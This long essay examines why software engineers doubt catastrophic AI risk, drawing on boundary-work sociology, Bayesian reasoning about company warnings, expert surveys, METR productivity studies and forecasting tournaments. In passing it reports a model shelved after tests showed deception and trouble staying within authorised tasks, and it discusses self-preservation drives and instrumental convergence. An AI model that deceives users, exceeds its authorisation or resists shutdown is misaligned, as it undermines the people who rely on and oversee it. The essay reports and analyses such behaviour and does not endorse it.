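Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He left a well-paid job two months before a record stock market listing, and people who leave such companies normally forfeit unearned shares. He also gained worldwide attention. Ball finds it odd that the resignation of a 27-year-old junior researcher started such a panic, since the claims were years old. But Coxon's account of what his colleagues believe at least helps in judging whether they are sincere. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity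 within a decade at more than 10 per cent while still working at Anthropic.

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up perhaps a month or so of sales. An engineer might see this as ordinary quality control. Customers don't want a product that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a company could hold it back without thinking about extinction at all.

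On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The announcement came 11 days after the listing, when Anthropic already had the investors' money. In a response to the essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

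Critics can reasonably cite that forecast as evidence that the delay will do little good. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic is insincere, because six weeks could cost the company a great deal of revenue if a rival took its customers, even if the delay postponed the danger by only two days.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Probability theory gives a way to decide how much to discount a company's warning. The listener estimates how likely the company would be to give the warning if the risk were high, and how likely if it were low. The ratio of these probabilities determines how far the listener should change their mind.

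Hanne, the ferry company's engineer, puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 2 per cent. Suppose she gets this figure by giving a one in five chance that the risk is 10 per cent and a four in five chance that it is negligible. A frontier company then issues a warning. Hanne thinks the company would do so 90 per cent of the time if the risk were 10 per cent, but also 80 per cent of the time if it were negligible, because warnings take little effort and bring publicity.

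In 100 possible worlds that fit Hanne's beliefs, the risk is high in 20, and the company warns in 18 of those. The risk is low in the other 80, and the company warns in 64 of those. So the risk is high in 18 of the 82 worlds with a warning, or 22 per cent. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe should rise from 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

Hanne's estimate should not fall either. If she decides that the warning is an advertisement and cuts her estimate to 1 per cent, she is treating a motive to exaggerate as evidence of safety. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to warn when the risk was low. In her example, silence would be more informative than the warning. The company stays silent in two of the high-risk worlds and 16 of the low-risk ones, so silence would lower her estimate to 1.1 per cent.

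A costly act can change her estimate more, because a company is less likely to do it without a good reason. The table uses invented probabilities for a delay in training and starts from the same 2 per cent in each case.

| What the company does | Probability if the risk is high | Probability if the risk is low | Hanne's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Delays training at a real cost to itself | 30% | 10% | 4.3% |
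| Delays training when this also suits its business | 30% | 25% | 2.3% |

The costly delay more than doubles her estimate, but most of the effect disappears if the company had commercial reasons to wait. People who disagree about what Anthropic's delay shows probably disagree about how often a company with little to fear would delay anyway.

These probabilities depend on whether the company is right about the risk, as well as whether it is sincere. A company whose staff are sincerely afraid but judge the risk badly might make real sacrifices even when the risk is low. If Hanne thinks that likely, she should raise her probabilities for the low-risk case, and even a large sacrifice will then change her estimate of the risk less.

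She should also be careful about resignations, which she tends to find convincing. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year if the risk is low, and a one in 1,000 chance if it is high. The chance that at least one person resigns this way is 92 per cent if the risk is low and 99 per cent if it is high, so learning only that somebody resigned should raise her estimate from 2 per cent to about 2.2. If she learned that exactly ten people had resigned, and each had decided independently, her estimate should rise to about 63 per cent. But colleagues talk to each other and may leave together, and ten resignations from one group of friends would be much weaker evidence.

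## The view that doubt protects a professional boundary

On this view, engineers doubt claims of catastrophic risk from AI partly because taking the risk seriously would mean sharing their authority over software with philosophers, safety researchers and politicians. Engineers sometimes tell people who sincerely warn about AI that they don't understand software. The engineers may be right, but saying so also helps them remain the people whose opinion of software counts.

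The idea comes from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. Philosophers had long failed to agree on what separates science from everything else, though journal editors and school administrators made the distinction every day. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Gieryn asked how scientists make it themselves. He used the term "boundary-work" for how they credit science with whichever qualities make it look better to the public than a rival.

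### Tyndall, the phrenologists and the Soviet Union

John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more public money and teaching posts for scientists. He faced competition from the Church and also from engineers, since many people in Britain believed that practical men had made the Industrial Revolution without help from science. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observable facts when he argued against the Church. He even backed a proposed experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after. When he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasised whichever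 side helped his argument at the time.

Tyndall lost one of those arguments as scientific adviser on lighthouses, a post he held from 1866 to 1882. He complained that the engineers had closed their minds to new ideas about lighting, but the government followed the engineers' advice. The engineers had built towers in the sea and, in the words of a historian whom Gieryn quotes, had little time for "speculative men of ideas". A software engineer may feel much the same when a philosopher explains how software could end the world.

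Gieryn's second case is phrenology, the practice of judging character from bumps on the skull. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, the phrenologist George Combe invited audiences to check its claims for themselves. The city's anatomists replied that only trained people could judge them. They and their allies kept Combe out of a university chair and refused phrenologists the use of a lecture hall. The philosopher William Hamilton, another critic, tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, which Combe believed controlled sexual activity, was larger in men. Hamilton found that it was larger in women, and Combe answered that phrenology was only an "estimative" science. The anatomists were protecting their own standing, but they were also right about phrenology.

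In the third case, from 1982, American officials wanted to restrict the publication of research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that university research was hardly to blame and pointed instead to espionage and equipment sales. The panel separated basic science from technology when it argued against controls, but stressed how much technology owed to basic science when it hinted that universities needed more money.

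Gieryn concludes that people do boundary-work for three purposes: to expand their authority into territory that another group claims, to exclude rivals by calling them amateurs or frauds, and to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for any harm. He called the second purpose monopolisation in 1983 and later renamed it expulsion.

### How engineers draw the line

Priests, philosophers and novelists have usually claimed the fate of humanity as their subject. An engineer who dismisses warnings about it as religion or fiction is claiming it for engineering, much as Tyndall claimed cattle plagues for science. Cegłowski does this when he compares believers to a cult. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote an early web browser and now invests in technology companies, also called AI risk a "cult", described its claims as "non-scientific" and asked what would falsify them. The UCL respondent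 who brought up sci-fi movies was similarly separating engineering from fiction.

Comparing the warning to a film can end the discussion before anyone has found a mistake in the argument. But Andreessen's question about falsification is a good one, as Tyndall's about prayer was. Researchers can't safely test whether AI would kill everyone, but they have started to test some of the smaller claims behind the warning, such as whether models work around restrictions.

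People who try to exclude rivals from the debate usually appeal to experience building AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told TechCrunch in 2017 that people like Stephen Hawking who called AI an existential threat "don't work in AI themselves". He said that those who did knew how hard it was to get anything working as a product. In 2020 Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, wrote that Elon Musk "has no idea what he is talking about" on AI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, so he was not a complete outsider.

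Programmers have a particular reason to judge people by what they have built, because they rarely have a professional licence and working code serves as their credential. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, expressed this attitude in a well-known line from 2000: "Talk is cheap. Show me the code." Asking for the code is an excellent way to settle whether a program works, but it helps less with forecasts about programs that nobody has written yet.

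Brooks's objection also became harder to use in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio began warning of catastrophic risk too. Anyone who had doubted the risk only because the people warning of it didn't work in AI should then have become more worried. Some Slashdot commenters instead put "experts" in scare quotes, which looks like moving the professional boundary to exclude them. But those commenters may never have considered working in AI a qualification.

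Software professionals resisted outside limits on their autonomy long before anyone proposed AI safety laws. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers as premature. In 2024 Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, just as they don't blame the maker of an electric motor when somebody puts it in a bomb.

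The 1982 panel had drawn almost the same distinction, between producing knowledge and using it. Ng's comparison partly answers concerns about misuse, but it answers concerns about a loss of control much less well, because in that case the motor itself would be the problem. Also, not all engineers resist outside rules, and the Hacker News commenter who wanted a legal code for software was asking for more of them.

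### How risk researchers draw it

People who fear AI also question their opponents' standing. After Mark Zuckerberg criticised talk of AI doom in 2017, Elon Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". On LessWrong, regulars used to tell newcomers to "read the Sequences", a collection of several hundred essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger. An engineer who has an objection but little spare time will probably not read them.

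In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, an ethnography of the AI safety field. They studied its web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described how people with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had formed an "epistemic community", a group that shares standards for what counts as knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings. Close networks and shared jargon helped the community gain influence, and a fairly small group gained a large say in policy. Members relied heavily on trust and reputation, which created a risk that they would all make the same mistake.

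Jargon and reputations don't show that AI safety research is wrong, since medicine has them too. But they give an outsider a reason to count the agreement of 50 safety researchers as fewer than 50 independent opinions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that the field publish its research materials and open its claims to verification, so that outsiders can challenge them.

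Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that definitions of the field shape its priorities and exclude some research that would reduce harm. If a paper on biased medical software doesn't count as safety research, its authors may lose funding and attention to people who study extinction. Critics like Timnit Gebru, who think talk of extinction is a distraction, therefore also have a professional interest in how safety is defined.

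When a safety researcher dismisses an engineer for not knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the complaint may be fair, because someone who doesn't know the term may not know the argument either. Field found that many AI experts don't know such terms. But a person can grasp an idea without its name. Hanne, the ferry company's engineer, has never heard of instrumental convergence. If a friend told her that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, she would see at once that this challenged her belief in the off switch. A safety researcher could find out whether she understood the argument by explaining it in plain words and listening to her reply.

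### Jobs and status

Engineers may be protecting their income as well as their standing. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey*, 12.1 per cent of respondents believed AI was a threat to their current job, 19.6 per cent were unsure and 68.3 per cent did not. Professional developers were slightly more confident than the rest. People still learning to code were less confident, with 15 per cent seeing a threat and 57.9 per cent seeing none.

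In 2025 the share of all respondents who saw no threat fell to 64 per cent, according to Stack Overflow. The company's later review, *A look back before we look forward* (2026), gives 63.6 per cent for learners alone, with 15 per cent seeing a threat. Because 63.6 rounds to 64, the review may list the results for all respondents under the wrong heading. If so, the share of all respondents who felt threatened rose from about 12 to 15 per cent in a year, still a small minority.

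The overview of Stack Overflow's 2026 survey covers happiness at work but not threats to jobs. Of the 18,876 people who answered, 33 per cent were not happy at work and 22 per cent were. Stack Overflow thinks the pace of innovation and an uncertain market have made it harder to feel comfortable in a job. Respondents were more positive about AI tools, with 62 per cent in favour of using them.

Other reports from 2026 suggest more anxiety. In October, *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) reported growing distrust of how AI may affect developers' jobs. In November, *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026) reported that junior developers were scared for their long-term careers. Those long-term fears don't contradict the earlier surveys, which asked about people's current jobs. A young developer may feel secure this year and still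 wonder whether the profession will exist in ten years. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) found that about half of a wider group of tech workers felt AI had made them more capable, while the other half felt shaken by it.

These interests could push engineers' beliefs in either direction. Someone who has spent 20 years learning to write good software has a reason to think of AI as clumsy autocomplete, because if it is, the skill keeps its value. But a junior developer who has watched an AI agent finish a week's work in an afternoon and has since applied for 80 jobs will find it easy to believe that AI is powerful.

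Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) offers slight evidence of the first effect. Among developers with more than ten years' experience, 20.7 per cent highly distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, compared with 17.5 per cent of those with up to five years. The more experienced group has more status to defend, but it has also seen more software fail, so experience could also explain the difference. *AI as a threat?*, a study of Reddit, is similarly ambiguous. It found that people whose work relies on mathematics and problem-solving were less concerned that AI would displace them. They may have been protecting their pride or judging their prospects correctly.

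The same 2025 survey asked developers when they would still ask another person for help if AI could do most coding tasks. Three-quarters chose "When I don't trust AI's answers". Stack Overflow concluded that this makes human developers "the ultimate arbiters of quality and correctness". The answers show only that developers would want a second opinion, not that they are the best judges. Stack Overflow built its business on programmers answering each other's questions, so it too has an interest in preserving a role for human expertise.

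Fear of unemployment is also different from fear of extinction. An engineer can expect AI to take every programming job in the country and still think it will never kill anyone. The job figures are at most evidence about doubts that AI will be capable, and they are weaker evidence about doubts that a capable system would do harm.

### Whose job it is to worry

Gieryn's point about blame also applies, in a more ordinary way, to how engineers divide up their work. In a study published in 2023, David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus explained that developers build AI products from many separate modules and people take responsibility only for the parts they directly control, so they may ignore harm that arises elsewhere.

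Dividing software into modules is good engineering, since the person who writes a ferry company's payment page shouldn't need to understand how the bank's computers work. But suppose one team trains a model, a second connects it to email, a third gives it a company credit card and a fourth sells the result to a chemicals supplier. Each team can test its own part and find nothing wrong, even though none has asked what the whole system could do.

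*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which everyone can plausibly pass the blame along the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that this can also happen inside a single organisation, where it may be impossible to identify one person accountable for a failure when several teams or levels of management share responsibility.

An engineer with these habits might doubt claims of catastrophic risk without trying to protect a professional boundary. A disaster that arises from the whole system is hard to see from inside one module, and nobody's job description includes looking for it. But thinking that a problem is someone else's responsibility is different from thinking that it won't happen. Widder and Nafus's interviews were about responsibility for the harms that AI guidelines cover, so they don't show how likely the engineers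 thought extinction was.

### What would count against the explanation

With enough effort, a sociologist can interpret almost any argument as defending a professional boundary, so this interpretation doesn't explain why Hanne holds one view rather than another. She expects AI to overtake her at her own work, so she doesn't seem to be defending her skill. The sociologist could reply that her faith in the off switch keeps engineers in control of AI. If she became frightened of AI, the sociologist could say that she was exaggerating the importance of her trade.

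Gieryn wrote that treating scientists' descriptions of their work as illusions that only serve their interests would assume "an unrealistically gullible public" and a cynical profession. His method requires evidence that people change their description of a subject to suit the opponent, as Tyndall did. An engineer might do the same by telling a philosopher who warns of catastrophe that software is predictable and people can always switch it off, then telling a politician who asks for a guarantee of safety that software is too complicated for anyone to give one. Both claims are common, but a researcher would have to show that the same people make both and switch between them depending on the audience.

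An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly. Researchers would give engineers an essay arguing that people could lose control of AI, with the same text for everyone but a different description of the author. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation for the doubt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Defence of a professional boundary | Engineers rate the essay lower if they think a philosopher wrote it than if they think an engineer did |
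| Distrust of AI companies | They rate it lowest if they think the author works for an AI company, even as an engineer |
| Experience of building software | They find the same faults in it whoever the author is |
| Not knowing the arguments | They become less doubtful after reading it, whoever the author is |

The essay would have to avoid technical claims that readers must take on trust, because they can reasonably believe an engineer over a philosopher about how a server works. The researchers should also test an essay arguing that the risk is small. Engineers defending a boundary should reject a philosopher's reassurance as readily as a warning. If they welcome Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the case for catastrophe, but dismiss Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to make it, they object to the conclusion, not to philosophers.

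It isn't clear that anyone has run such an experiment on software engineers. The forum comments give a little evidence, mostly against this explanation. Hardly anyone on Slashdot or Hacker News said that engineers were better judges of the risk than AI researchers, though people rarely admit to defending their status. Responses to the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" are more useful because its signers worked at AI companies, and many presumably write code for a living. Critics could hardly say that they had never shipped anything, and the suspicions O'Callahan reported were about hype and regulatory capture instead.

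## Whether closeness to AI makes someone a better judge of its risks

People who fear an AI catastrophe often say that engineers doubt it because they have never come across the arguments. If so, a few hours of reading would teach someone more about the danger than years of writing software. Engineers who trust their own experience believe that people who write about the danger would worry less if they had to keep a real system running. The two sides disagree about what kind of knowledge helps someone judge a risk that has never materialised. Surveys, an experiment on developers and several forecasting contests offer some evidence.

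### Whether doubters know the arguments

The main evidence that doubters don't know the arguments is the 2025 survey by Field, who emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent replied, and 111 people responded in all. Field reports that 16 per cent worked in industry, which would be about 18 people, but the published averages are only possible if 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers answered. In a group of seven, one person changing their answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the average by more than half a point.

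The table gives each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
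| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The gap between industry and safety researchers on the first statement is too large for one or two people's answers to explain. But the industry respondents also leaned towards agreeing that researchers should be concerned. Hanne, the ferry company's engineer, could agree with both statements.

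The industry respondents seem to have given the subject some thought. On average they slightly doubted that people can always turn AI off, and slightly agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge. They were also a little firmer than the safety researchers in rejecting the idea that safety work is a waste of time.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that subgoals such as staying switched on help with almost any main goal. An AI agent rebooking 3,000 ferry passengers can't finish if someone switches it off halfway, and staying on would help just as much if it were cancelling their bookings instead.

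Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field summarises the result as only 21 per cent having heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

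Even that 5 per cent may come mostly from the seven safety researchers, who knew the field's vocabulary and were much more worried than everyone else. If all seven knew the term well, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowing it made no difference to anyone else's opinion. Most of these researchers had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported Field's survey.

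The correlation also does not show that learning the term makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the idea silly. Many respondents also seem to have held the idea without knowing its name, since 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge. Among those who knew the term, 29 per cent still expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

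In the same survey, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning ideas such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how uncertain quantities depend on one another. A sceptic could use this to accuse them of ignorance, but a person can understand why a system might resist being switched off without knowing what a Markov random field is.

Field tested the effect of the arguments more directly by giving each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. The passages were one by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, and a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could easily have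 missed a modest effect. Reading for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for studying an argument. But if doubters only needed to hear the case once, at least some of these passages should have had a clear effect.

Some of the doubters had specific objections. One said that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same reasoning applied to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors, would eventually predict impossibly small ones. That objection may be wrong, but the respondent clearly understood that the argument relied on a trend continuing.

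### Two surveys at Harvard

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely than other students to agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of the 273 students agreed overall; 98 had taken such a class and 175 had not. If the two groups held the same views, a difference that large would arise by chance only about five times in 1,000. The result counts against the idea that learning how AI works makes people less afraid of it.

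Students who choose a class on AI may already expect AI to be powerful, so the class may not have changed their minds. Two of the four authors belonged to a student AI safety group, which may have made worried students more eager to take part. Results from students after a semester of lectures also may not apply to engineers who have spent ten years fixing other people's code.

The students also answered an open question about their biggest concerns. Of the 134 answers that Hirabayashi and colleagues sorted, 44 were about job losses and nine were about extinction. About 40 per cent of the students wanted extinction risk treated as a global priority, yet it appeared in only about 7 per cent of the answers to the open question in the same survey. This makes it more plausible that the two large surveys of AI researchers, one asking for probabilities and the other for the top worry, were both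 accurate.

The other survey took place in March 2026, at a public talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also co-wrote the paper about the survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares the answers 89 people gave to a questionnaire before and after the event. The event lasted about an hour, including a discussion in which the host raised counterarguments.

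Before the talk, people who had read a lot about the risk gave much the same estimates as people who had read little. This is evidence against a simple link between knowing the arguments and being worried, but only among people who chose to attend. Someone who had read the arguments and thought them nonsense would probably not have come.

After the talk, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject gave a higher probability, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. These results are better evidence than Field's readings are that the arguments can persuade newcomers. But the newcomers had just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker, and the organisers didn't ask them again a month later. The audience may also have felt some pressure to agree, even though the survey was anonymous.

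Together, these surveys support a weak version of the claim about ignorance. Many technically skilled people don't know the AI safety literature, and some would worry more if they did. But other people know the arguments and still doubt them, and nobody has measured how many software engineers are in each group.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he says it is an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know nothing about it to be afraid, and he describes a different pattern.

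The people who made and tested the guidance systems knew how much judgement went into the published accuracy figures, so they had some doubts. Those who were committed to the missiles but relied on other people's figures were the most certain. People who distrusted the missile programme or supported a rival technology were the least certain. Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers, attacked the reliability of missiles during the 1964 presidential campaign. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips into a trough for the committed users and then rises steeply for the opponents.

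Software engineers are hard to place on this graph. An engineer who sends requests to a model is a user of it, while the researchers who trained it are its makers. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, engineers who are committed to AI tools should be more certain about them than the researchers are. The frontier-company staff who signed the July 2026 letter were uneasy about what they were making, which loosely fits the pattern, but they chose to sign and may not be typical.

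Engineers may also be moving further from the work of programming. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that engineers feel less in control of the code when they program with AI, and that they increasingly manage agents and place some trust in their work. These differences were larger for more experienced engineers. An engineer who sees a finished program but didn't watch the agent write it is like an officer who has read a missile's accuracy figures but never worked on its guidance system.

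But many engineers are not committed to AI, and plenty distrust its output. An engineer whose employer insists on an AI assistant may feel more like Goldwater than like a missile officer. Some engineers are probably in each of the three positions.

Certainty about a technology is also different from low concern about it. The missile officers were certain that the missiles would work, and a person equally certain about AI might be terrified. Field mentions two computer scientists who work on AI and are very sure of their views. Yampolskiy gives a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun gives less than 1 per cent. At the Harvard event, people whose estimates of the risk rose also tended to become more confident in them.

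A pollster could test this idea by asking engineers and AI researchers for the lowest and highest probabilities of catastrophe they would find reasonable. An engineer who answered "between 0 and 1 per cent" would be more certain and less worried than a researcher who answered "between 1 and 30 per cent". An engineer who answered "between 90 and 95 per cent" would also be more certain than the researcher, but much more worried. The large developer surveys include neither question.

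O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London give some weight to AI researchers' closeness to the technology when they use their survey to counter speculation about extinction. But they give it none when they criticise AI Impacts for relying on researchers' forecasts. The two views are hard to hold together at full strength, because if researchers can't foresee whether AI will kill everyone, their lack of worry is as poor a guide as their 5 per cent estimate. The UCL team could reply that researchers know what AI is doing now. That is a good reason to listen to them about misinformation and misuse, but a weak one for relying on them about extinction.

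### Developers' judgement of their own speed

If working with AI makes people good judges of it, developers should at least be able to tell whether it speeds them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this question, run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they were allowed to do with AI.

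The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, with or without AI, but they were wrong about the difference AI made. Screen recordings suggest one possible reason for this error. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

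Machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 38 per cent, and economists predicted 39 per cent. The developers were closer to the truth than either group of outsiders, so knowing the work seems to have helped a little, but they too predicted a cut, when the time actually rose.

Developers in this experiment overrated AI, so the results don't show that developers underrate it. They show that daily use can give someone a strong but mistaken impression of what AI is doing, even when they could have checked it by timing their work. That should lower confidence in claims like "I use it every day, so I know it's harmless", and equally in claims that AI must be dangerous because it feels so powerful.

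The experiment was small, and the projects were unusual, averaging 1.1 million lines of code and having very high standards. The developers knew these projects so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows down developers elsewhere. The models were also much weaker than today's.

In August 2025, METR started a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the original study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with a margin of error from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

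METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers were so keen on AI that they no longer wanted to do half their tasks without it, which made its effect harder to measure. Between 30 and 50 per cent told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

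In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, mostly recruited online and through professional contacts. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate chart.

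The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when the first experiment measured a slowdown. METR doubts that these estimates were accurate, although the two results could both be right because they came from different people doing different work. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed the largest gains, of ten times or more. It could see the finished work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

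METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR suspects, without much confidence, that they were more careful because they knew how wrong the developers in the first experiment had been. If that is the reason, learning about past errors may improve judgement more than extra months of using AI. The staff's actual gains are still uncertain. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI model estimated how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of the staff would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR believes the real gains were substantially smaller.

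### Specialists against skilled forecasters

Forecasting contests show whether people who know a field can predict it. The best-known contest on existential risk ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as accuracy.

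In a forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The gap between the two groups barely narrowed during the tournament. Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't easily explain this, because the superforecasters had months to discuss them with specialists and a reason to get the answer right.

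Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
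| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is the tournament's best evidence for trusting specialists on how capable AI will become. But the four results are weaker evidence than they seem, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a person who failed to foresee that would probably have got all four questions wrong.

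The experts may also have been right about AI because experts in general expected more change. They did worse on the tournament's questions about climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also more optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed higher than either group predicted. People who have chosen to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which would make their forecasts accurate only when progress is fast.

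Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The respondent in Field's survey who objected to extrapolating from a graph was relying on the kind of judgement that did worse here. But a trend that held for three years can still break later, and many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

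The more accurate forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. So the superforecasters' mistakes about mathematics benchmarks are a reason to trust them less about AI's progress, but not evidence that their 0.38 per cent estimate of the risk is too low. That estimate also depends on beliefs about control, motives and institutions, which the mathematics questions didn't test.

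### Predicting how well AI will write code

Working software engineers' experience should help them most in predicting AI's coding ability, but no contest seems to have scored them as a group on those predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that computer scientists and industry professionals did not make systematically different predictions from economists and policy professionals. If working near AI gave people special foresight, their forecasts should differ from those of economists.

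The panel underestimated progress in coding. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was smaller than it looked, but GPT-5.2 still reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

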